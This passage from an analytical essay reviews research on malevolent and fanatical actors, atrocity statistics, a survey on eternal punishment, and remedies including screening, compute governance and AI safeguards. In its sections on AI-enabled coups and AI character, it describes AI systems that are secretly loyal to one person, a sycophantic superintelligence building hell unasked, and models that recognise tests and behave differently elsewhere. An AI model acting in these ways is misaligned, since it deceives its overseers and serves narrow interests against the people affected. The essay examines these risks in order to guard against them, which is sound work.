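| Fanatical actors, under any kind of regime | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors | 40 million | 16% |
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes | 76 million | 30% |
| Democracies | – | under 3% |

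The first two rows sort the deaths by motive and the others by regime, so the two sets overlap. Totalitarian regimes with fanatical aims account for 138 million deaths. About 15% of the deaths fall in neither of the first two rows.

Althaus and his coauthors say that they aren't historians and that many of their decisions are debatable. They split the Second World War into three entries. For the Taiping Rebellion, the Dungan Revolt and the Congo, they include deaths from hunger and disease because the records are too poor to separate these from deaths by direct violence. They estimate that direct violence caused only about half the deaths in the two Chinese conflicts. Adjusting for world population would probably have put the Napoleonic Wars in the top ten and reduced the number of fanatical entries to seven.

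Their most important decision is which famines to count. They include the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because there is evidence that Stalin deliberately made it worse. They exclude the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed around 30 million people, because it seems to have been the unintended result of delusional farming theories. They also exclude famines in British India that killed about 25 to 30 million. Yet the 2020 essay treated the Great Leap Forward as one of the main atrocities for which Mao was responsible.

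Excluding the famines has little effect on the overall result. If we add the deaths from Mao's famine and count them all as fanatical, and add those from India's famines and count none, the fanatical share falls from 69% to about 65%. The Chinese famine of 1907, which Althaus says would also be included, would lower it further. The exclusion matters more for the older argument about personality. If Mao didn't mean those people to starve, their deaths are evidence of the harm that dogmatic certainty can do, but much weaker evidence of what a cruel man does with power.

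Another complaint, made to Althaus privately, was that the method is circular, because anyone who looks only at deliberate killing will find fanatics. He reasonably replied that people also kill deliberately for land, money or strategic advantage, as in two of the ten entries. A harder problem is that the people who proposed the theory also decided which atrocities were fanatical. And since Hitler, Stalin and Mao were both malevolent and fanatical, the count can't show how much harm either trait would have done without the other.

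### A survey on eternal punishment

Retributivism is the view that it is good in itself for wrongdoers to suffer. Most people are retributivists to some degree, but they want to punish only a few serious offenders, and only within limits. To find out how many people would go much further, Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries. They kept 1,084 after removing people who failed attention checks, didn't report answering with complete honesty, gave no valid age or badly contradicted themselves, as someone would by saying that 80% of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and 60% deserves unbearable pain forever.

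Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale. A participant counted as "consistent and concerning" only if they agreed with a statement, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity (about 80 million people) deserves this.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
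| If hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people forever | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Wanting to create hell correlated at 0.25 with sadism, on a scale that didn't ask whether people deserve to suffer. Its correlations with several statements meant to capture fanaticism ranged from 0.26 to 0.37. The strongest was with the view that society should always uphold the respondent's core beliefs, whether or not others agree. These correlations are weak to moderate, since 0.25 corresponds to only about 6% of the variation. People who tend to agree with any statement would also push up the figures for fanaticism.

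The survey has serious weaknesses. In Pakistan only 13% of the sample met the criteria, and even their answers were inconsistent. About 51% of them agreed that we should create hell, 25% also chose "forever", and only 10.5% also said that at least 1% of humanity deserves it. So Pakistan's place in the lower group may reflect careless answers more than mild views.

Comparing countries is also difficult because the British and American participants came from one website, Prolific, and those in the other four countries came from another, Positly. The choice of website can make a big difference. In the United States, 39% of the Prolific participants were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% in a Positly sample. None of the samples was representative, and translation may have changed the meaning of the questions.

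It is also unclear what respondents meant by agreeing. The authors suggest that many people in a hurry may read such a question as "Evil people: Yay or boo?", but they add that a sufficiently powerful AI could make carrying out a wish as quick and abstract as answering a survey. The results don't show that a tenth of Americans would really build a hell, but they do make it hard to believe that nobody would want to, and one such person in charge of a dictatorship would be enough.

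### War, punishment and lock-in

Fanaticism could lead to catastrophe by making wars more likely. Wars are costly, so two rational sides should usually both prefer some deal to fighting. Drawing on the scholars James Fearon and Christopher Blattman, Althaus and his co-authors go through five reasons why they may fail to reach one, and argue that fanaticism worsens four:

- Overconfidence. The Islamic State took on a coalition backed by the United States with a budget of perhaps $2 billion, against American military spending in the hundreds of billions.
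- Sacred values. If two sides both regard a holy site in Jerusalem as beyond price, neither can offer the other enough to give it up.
- Leaders who don't bear the costs. Fanatics set up autocracies, whose rulers can stay safe while others die. Sometimes the population wants the war as well.
- Promises that nobody can enforce. People believe a fanatic's threats more readily than his promises, because they know he thinks they are evil.

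The exception is uncertainty about the other side's strength and resolve, where fanaticism makes no clear difference.

Punishment is a more speculative route. Althaus and his co-authors know of no serious theologian who has proposed building a hell, and most believers would think it blasphemous, since in both Christianity and Islam judgement belongs to God. But some fanatics try to make prophecies come true. The Islamic State wasted resources on holding Dabiq, a town of little strategic value, because a prophecy placed the final battle there. A sycophantic superintelligence might even build heaven and hell unasked, to give a believer the world his scriptures describe. Secular ideologies could do something similar to "traitors" or "counterrevolutionaries", as the Soviet Union did in the Gulag.

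Fanatics could also prevent better futures without torturing anyone. Some longtermists hope for a long reflection, a period in which humanity thinks carefully about its values before doing anything irreversible. People with different values could then trade. Someone who cares about bliss and someone who cares about wisdom might agree on a society that has both. No such arrangement could satisfy both Nazis and Jews, and fanatics often regard any compromise as betrayal. They also object to so many ways of living that they might forbid most of what would make a future good, including happy digital minds.

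Fanatics could cause suffering on an astronomical scale without conquering the world, because controlling 1% of the reachable universe could be enough. Althaus and his co-authors think such an enclave might last, because AI could crush opposition at home while strong defences kept outsiders away. They observe that internal protest has never brought down the most totalitarian and fanatical regimes. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge.

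### AI aligned with a fanatic

An intent-aligned AI would give a fanatic exactly what he asked for. It is less clear whether a more sophisticated kind of alignment would help.

One proposal is that an AI should do what a person would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more like the person they wished to be. Althaus and his co-authors doubt that this would make a fanatic harmless, because he may wish to be more devout and unwavering, and may regard any change in his beliefs as heresy. They imagine the leader of a theocracy who gains access to superintelligence in 2040, after a lifetime of torturing and executing people. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was pointless atrocities. An AI that cared about his wishes might spare him this and reshape the world to fit his faith instead.

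Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed an early version of the idea, thought a terrorist group able to build an aligned superintelligence might have had to become humble enough along the way to aim it at something better. The authors reply that terrorists could steal the technology, and that the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons without becoming any wiser.

The strength of this argument depends on what counts as "knowing more". If the fanatic can veto any evidence he dislikes, the authors are clearly right. But if the procedure makes him consider all the evidence first, his values might change a great deal, and nobody knows how often that would happen. The authors accept that such a procedure might be possible, and that some fanatics might even agree to it if they were sure it would prove them right.

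The alternative is to train an AI on fixed principles that don't depend on what any user wants. This could work if sensible people choose the principles, and it seems safer to the authors. But fanatics might choose a holy book or *Mein Kampf*.

One reader thought this argument should be the centre of the essay, but he drew a different lesson from it. If obedience is dangerous whenever the wrong person gives the orders, he would rather hold everyone who gives orders accountable than try to identify dangerous beliefs, because someone has to decide which ideologies count as fanatical.

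### Why fanaticism may lose

Althaus and his co-authors estimate that between 500 million and a billion people, or 6–12% of humanity, could count as fanatics. The estimate is very rough. They say they measure fanaticism by support for ideological violence, but their American figure relies on 50 million people who agree that God has called Christians to "exercise dominion" over society, which needn't involve violence. Much of their other data is 10 to 20 years old.

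Fanatics had far less power than such numbers might suggest. When the essay came out, shortly before the war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, the authors counted three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together they had about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output.

Althaus and his co-authors expect that fanaticism is more likely to die out than to take over the world. Fanatics make bad allies, because they hate fanatics of other creeds as well as moderates. They also reason poorly. The Nazis, for example, hampered their own nuclear programme by rejecting "Jewish physics", and drove some of Europe's best scientists to their enemies. People who can choose where to live usually move towards open societies. These handicaps add up over time, so the authors think fanatics' prospects get worse the longer it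 takes to develop AI that matches human abilities.

One reason for doubt is that fanatical regimes can think clearly about weapons even if they believe nonsense about everything else, and they can steal technology they fail to develop themselves. They are also readier to stage coups and use methods that others rule out. Much of the authors' optimism rests on the fact that the leading AI companies are American. Another reader thought this far too hopeful. He argued that a country that won the race to superintelligence would by default stop being a liberal democracy, because whoever directed the AI, perhaps a chief executive and a board, would be in charge.

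### Conquerors and liberal states

One critic pointed out that the Mongols killed on a vast scale because they wanted an empire, so a magic wand that removed fanaticism would prevent the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan. The authors replied that the wand might still have prevented or reduced eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and that a conqueror has no reason to want anyone to suffer forever. They added that Genghis Khan may have believed that heaven had chosen him. The critic answered that the early Mongol Empire was religiously tolerant.

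The critic thought that the real cause was an imbalance of power, and that ideology often merely accompanies wars that would have happened anyway. The authors countered that the period from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States was overwhelmingly dominant, was unusually peaceful, so what matters is the values of whoever has the power. The critic replied that values can change, and that only a spread of power protects anyone when they do. This seems the stronger point for a future with a permanent ruler, because nobody could correct a mistake about the ruler's character.

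An Indonesian sociologist brought up the violence of liberal states. In 1965–66, anti-communist massacres in Indonesia killed between 500,000 and a million people, with encouragement and intelligence support from Western powers. She argued that ideology can be most dangerous when it looks like plain reason. Althaus agreed that the United States bears substantial responsibility, but he attributed the killings to fanatical anti-communism and saw them as a betrayal of liberal principles.

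Other readers found this too convenient, since communists also say that Stalin betrayed their principles. Althaus replied that the CIA had to hide what it was doing because the American system forbade it, and the files eventually came out, whereas Leninism prescribes concentrating power in one party and suppressing class enemies. He has a point about the institutions, but liberalism is bound to look good if a liberal state's worst acts count as fanaticism and its best ones as liberalism. When one reader warned liberals against thinking they were safe from error, Althaus said he could "certainly agree".

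Longtermism is open to the same suspicion. A reader who admired the essay pointed out that someone prone to certainty could use an almost infinitely valuable future to justify anything in the present. The essay had already made a similar concession in a footnote, which says that effective altruism may itself risk becoming fanatical. This is one reason the essay promotes classical liberalism instead.

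## What could keep such people from power and from advanced AI?

In 2020, Althaus and Baumann concentrated on identifying dangerous individuals, mainly through better personality tests. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), Althaus and his co-authors put more hope in controlling who gets advanced AI and which requests it will carry out. They say that most of these ideas aren't new and that most of their recommendations are tentative.

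### Testing people for malevolence

Psychologists mostly measure dark traits with questionnaires and interviews. This can work in anonymous research, where people have little reason to lie. But a clever candidate for high office won't admit to enjoying other people's pain. Althaus and Baumann therefore want "manipulation-proof" measures, which are very hard to cheat.

One option is to ask people who have known the candidate. Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025) note in *Personality Genomics* that in ordinary research, ratings by friends and family tend to give similar results to self-reports. This offers little reassurance about a malevolent candidate, who may have charmed, bribed or frightened the raters. Subordinates may also worry that a powerful boss will work out who criticised him. Reports by associates are probably most useful early in a career, before the person has much power over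 anyone.

Another option is to measure reactions that people can't easily control. A researcher might show someone distressing pictures and record their brain activity, pupil size, or how strongly they blink at a sudden noise. Someone who feels no distress at suffering should react less. In one study of children aged four to seven, weaker pupil responses to negative images predicted later conduct problems. But many of the effects are small, and researchers would probably have to calibrate such a test on diagnosed psychopaths, who may differ from the people it is meant to identify.

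Harris (2024) makes the most optimistic case for these tests in *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence to tackle x- and s-risks*, a self-described "initial braindump". Harris would start with effective altruist organisations and small AI companies, then move on to leading AI companies and politicians. Employers could treat the result as one piece of information among many. Harris thinks noisy screening is probably better than none, and points out that American agencies use polygraphs widely despite their unreliability.

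William McAuliffe, whose doctorate was on how people distort their answers to such tests, was much less hopeful. He replied to Harris that measures that are harder to cheat are usually much noisier, so the easily cheated ones often predict an individual's behaviour better. He also said the topic was not neglected, because psychologists have long studied faking. Another commenter, Clare Diane, answered that several objective measures could be combined, and that high costs might be acceptable for a few very important posts. That could be right, but nobody in the discussion could name a combination that works.

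Althaus and Baumann compare screening to a top-secret security clearance, for which investigators interview former spouses, colleagues and neighbours, read medical and psychiatric records, and sometimes use a polygraph. People accept such scrutiny when the stakes are high, though they wouldn't for a routine job. A reader of the 2020 essay asked why countries don't already require this clearance for every important post. He suspected that whatever stops them would also prevent tests of malevolence.

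A test for malevolence that everyone trusted could still turn private suspicion into common knowledge. Many people suspected early on that Hitler and Stalin were malevolent, but supporters could dismiss the accusation as slander, and accusers risked reprisals. A test only helps, though, where somebody has the authority to turn a candidate away, as in a party or a company. It wouldn't stop someone who takes power with an army.

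### What the error rates would mean

Even a good test would make many mistakes, because highly malevolent people are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a test catches 90% of malevolent people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The table shows the results for 10,000 candidates.

| | If 1% are malevolent | If 10% are malevolent |
|---|---|---|
| Malevolent candidates | 100 | 1,000 |
| Malevolent candidates caught | 90 | 900 |
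| Malevolent candidates missed | 10 | 100 |
| Other candidates wrongly flagged | 495 | 450 |
| All flagged candidates | 585 | 1,350 |
| Share of flagged candidates who are malevolent | 15% | 67% |

In the first case, about five out of six flagged people are flagged wrongly. The second case may be closer to the truth for powerful jobs, since researchers found a 12.9% rate of psychopathy among managers and some other professionals.

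A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. If the 585 flagged people took another test with the same accuracy, it would flag 81 of the 90 malevolent ones and about 25 of the 495 others. About 77% of the people flagged twice would then be malevolent, although 19 of the original 100 would have been missed. The gain would be smaller if both tests tended to be wrong about the same people, which is why Clare Diane wanted measures with uncorrelated errors.

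The harm these mistakes do depends on what happens to the people flagged. Turning away 495 decent people may be tolerable when thousands of other able candidates want the job, but publicly labeling them malevolent would be cruel. The reader who brought up security clearances suggested limiting the consequences, so that someone who failed could still have friends and a good career, but not become president. If the consequences were harsher, even harmless people would have reason to oppose the test.

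Governments could also abuse such tests by declaring their opponents psychopaths. A valid test might make false accusations easier to refute, but only if someone independent runs it. Althaus and Baumann also worry that using brain scans may be unfair, because it means judging people by traits they can't change instead of by what they have done. They reply that selection procedures already favour innate traits such as intelligence. This is true, but failing an intelligence test carries less stigma than failing a test for psychopathy.

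### Genetic selection

The most controversial part of the 2020 essay concerns future children. Parents using in vitro fertilisation can already choose among embryos, and later technologies might repeat the selection over many generations in a laboratory or build a genome from scratch. Althaus and Baumann expect that extraordinarily intelligent humans created with such methods would hold a great deal of power, so it would be especially important that they weren't sadists or psychopaths.

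Althaus and Baumann stress that they "do not advocate for genetic enhancement per se". They argue only that if it happens, people should select against malevolent traits, and they think it would be premature to advocate this publicly. To target the extreme tail, parents might avoid embryos whose genetic scores for dark traits are above, say, the 99th percentile, which would barely change the average. They warn that shifting personality by more than one or two standard deviations could do more harm than good, since too much trust makes people easy to exploit and some narcissism may be useful in an entrepreneur.

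The worst misuse they describe is a regime breeding people to be obedient. It could classify rebelliousness as an "antisocial tendency" and select against it, which would remove one of the main obstacles to permanent tyranny. This is a very serious objection, since the proposal is supposed to make tyranny less likely.

Personality is also hard to predict from DNA in practice. Althaus and Baumann put its heritability, the share of the differences between people that is associated with genetic differences, at roughly 30–50%, based mostly on studies of twins and other relatives. But Schwaba and colleagues review studies of up to 1.14 million people and find that common genetic variants account for only about 10% of the differences in a typical trait. Thousands of variants may be involved, each with a tiny effect. Part of the gap between the two estimates probably comes from rare variants and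 from genes that interact with one another or with the environment.

Suppose that dark traits resemble other personality traits and, generously, that a genetic score captures the full 10% of variation. The score would then correlate with the trait at about 0.32, the square root of 0.10. If both follow a bell curve, avoiding every embryo in the top 1% of scores would remove only about 6% of the people who would have been in the top 1% for the trait. Better data on rare variants could raise that share. The variants linked to personality also have widespread links with health and social outcomes, so selecting against one trait would have side effects.

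Althaus and Baumann thought it might be particularly cost-effective to persuade the consumer DNA-testing company 23andMe to offer its customers tests of dark traits. Even 5% of its more than 10 million customers would have made a sample of half a million, about the size at which studies of personality genes began to succeed. But 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and about 1.9 million customers, or 15%, then asked it to delete their data (Fortune, 2025). TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit run by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, offered $305 million for the company. In July it announced that it had bought the testing and research businesses and would keep them running (TTAM Research Institute, 2025).

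So somebody could still make the proposal, but customers have good reason to be wary. A breach in 2023 exposed the data of nearly 7 million people. Smalley (2026) reports in *23andMe successor settles with California for $6 million over cybersecurity failings* that the holding company left over from the old 23andMe agreed in October 2026 to pay California $6 million over the breach, subject to court approval. A leak that linked people's names and DNA to their scores for sadism would be much worse.

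### Political remedies

Most political remedies are old. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that much of political science is about keeping power out of the wrong hands, and that checks and balances, the separation of powers and democracy may be among the best answers. They add in a footnote that choosing officials by lot would make malevolent people as common among leaders as in the population, which might be an improvement if elections favour the ruthless.

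Both essays recommend reducing polarisation, because people who see their opponents as mortal enemies will forgive almost anything in their own leader. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and his co-authors favour political scientist Lee Drutman's proposal for proportional representation in the United States. Parties that need coalition partners have less reason to call everyone else evil. But proportional representation is no guarantee against polarisation. Weimar Germany, the essay's main example of polarisation, had it, and the combined Communist and Nazi vote there rose from 13% in 1928 to 56% in 1933.

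Althaus and his co-authors don't consider any political remedy exceptionally important, tractable and neglected all at once. But governments and donors spend so much in this area that even small improvements could be valuable. Althaus and his co-authors also favour cooperation between the great powers, partly because wars help fanatics. By their own crude count, more than 70% of major revolutions between 1900 and 2010 took place during great-power conflicts or resulted directly from them.

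Althaus has also become more pessimistic about technological fixes for malevolence. He now prefers what he calls "down-to-earth" measures, such as investigative journalism, paying whistleblowers' legal costs, and workshops on recognising malevolent people. He thinks journalism may be most effective before a party has rallied around a candidate. These measures rely on evidence of how people behave, so they avoid some of the problems of a brain scan, although a ruthless politician can still intimidate witnesses.

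### Keeping AI out of the wrong hands

In 2020 Althaus and Baumann proposed screening the people whose feedback trains AI. These people judge an AI's behaviour, and the system learns to do more of what they approve of. If one person or a small jury trained a very powerful AI this way, their characters could matter enormously. The same would be true of the first people whose brains are copied onto a computer, if that ever becomes possible.

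The 2026 essay still suggests screening the people who give feedback on AI, but as one of many suggestions. That seems right, because when many people each contribute a few judgements, one sadist among them has little influence. The few people who write their instructions or choose the AI's principles have a great deal of influence, so screening them would make more sense. However, they may also be the ones who decide whether any screening happens.

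Compute governance means controlling the computing power that advanced AI needs. Althaus and his co-authors compare it to controls on uranium, which slowed the spread of nuclear weapons enough that only nine states have them. Specialised chips are easier to track than ideas. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and further proposals include measures against smuggling and chips that can verify their location. Althaus and his co-authors would also keep the largest data centres out of autocracies, where a ruler could seize them.

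Export controls are controversial because they may increase tension with China and encourage it to develop its own chips. More tension would work against the authors' hope for better relations between the US and China. Because the controls apply by country, they might keep computing power from a fanatical government abroad, but they wouldn't stop a malevolent executive or president at home.

Information security can help protect a finished model from theft. Training produces a large file of numbers called weights, and anyone who steals it can run the AI if they have enough chips. In the 1940s the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the Manhattan Project's bomb designs to the Soviet Union despite strong precautions. Citing an analysis by the research organisation RAND, Althaus and his co-authors judged in February 2026 that AI companies were not prepared for attacks by capable states. Several companies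 and think tanks were working on the problem. But better security does not stop a model's legitimate owner from misusing it, and a company that publishes its weights for anyone to download gives up this protection.

### AI-enabled coups

Neither chip controls nor security would stop someone who already has access to the most powerful AI. The 2026 essay draws on *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report on this danger by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought. In one of the report's scenarios, AI systems are secretly loyal to a particular person. In another, a small group has exclusive access to abilities that would help it seize power.

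Their main safeguard is to have the AI refuse to help with a coup. A company would write this rule into the model's specification, the document that sets out how the model should behave, and train the model to put the rule above requests from the company's own executives and from government officials. They also recommend auditing models for secret loyalties, publishing the specification so outsiders can check it, and giving more people access to the same capabilities so that no small group has a monopoly.

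This remedy has an advantage over personality tests because it doesn't require identifying malevolent people in advance. But the person most able to carry out a coup may also be able to retrain the model or remove the rule, so the safeguard depends on other people noticing and objecting. Wider access protects against a monopoly but also gives powerful tools to more people, some of whom are probably malevolent.

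Another proposal is to build AI that follows the law, since coups are illegal by definition. But Hitler became dictator in 1933 partly through an act of parliament that let his government make laws without parliament. An AI that followed whatever law was in force might have obeyed him. To refuse on principle, an AI would need its own judgement about what power is legitimate, and its developers would have to trust that judgement.

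### The character of AI systems

Althaus and his co-authors think that AI's character may be one of the most important influences on the long-term future, particularly if humans lose control. They contrast a universe of "misaligned super-Buddhas" with one of "super-Stalins". Humans would control neither, but the first would probably contain far less suffering. Even an AI that only gives advice could improve a fanatic's ideas, or make them worse by flattering him.

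Developers can influence an AI's character at several stages. Althaus and his coauthors would rather add examples of compassion and humility to the training text than remove *Mein Kampf* and similar books, because filtering doesn't work well and an AI that hasn't learned about fanaticism can't argue against it. In one experiment, conversations with GPT-4 durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, partly because the model had detailed knowledge of the theories. Later in training, developers can train the model to follow a written constitution, as Anthropic does with Claude. They can also show it pairs of fanatical and balanced reasoning and train it to prefer the balanced kind.

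To check the result, the authors want tests for fanatical traits in AI. A company could refuse to release a model that did badly, regulators could require a minimum standard, and customers could choose a different product. As an example of why this might be needed, the authors cite Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which produced antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. Organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute already test models for other dangers, and in February 2026 the authors still hoped that such groups would start testing for fanaticism too.

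An AI that recognises one of these tests might, like a person, give the expected answers and behave differently elsewhere. This problem may be easier to solve for AI, because developers can examine a model's internal workings and test it thousands of times, which nobody can do with a politician. Another risk is that a government could label its critics' views "fanatical" to make AI systems suppress them.

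### Rules for a world with AGI

Even if moderate people build AGI first, they will have to decide how much power to give everyone else. They could give each group its own territory or share of resources to run as it likes. That would keep the peace, but a fanatical group could torture people inside its borders. They could instead have all groups make decisions jointly, which seems safer to Althaus and his co-authors but would still give fanatics a vote.

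They suggest that a founding constitution for such a world should forbid anyone to deliberately inflict extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. They think this may be its most important provision, and it would leave people free to disagree about nearly everything else. They leave the details to future work, but enforcement would be difficult. Whoever polices the rule would need to see inside every territory and be strong enough to overrule its rulers, and malevolent people would want that kind of position.
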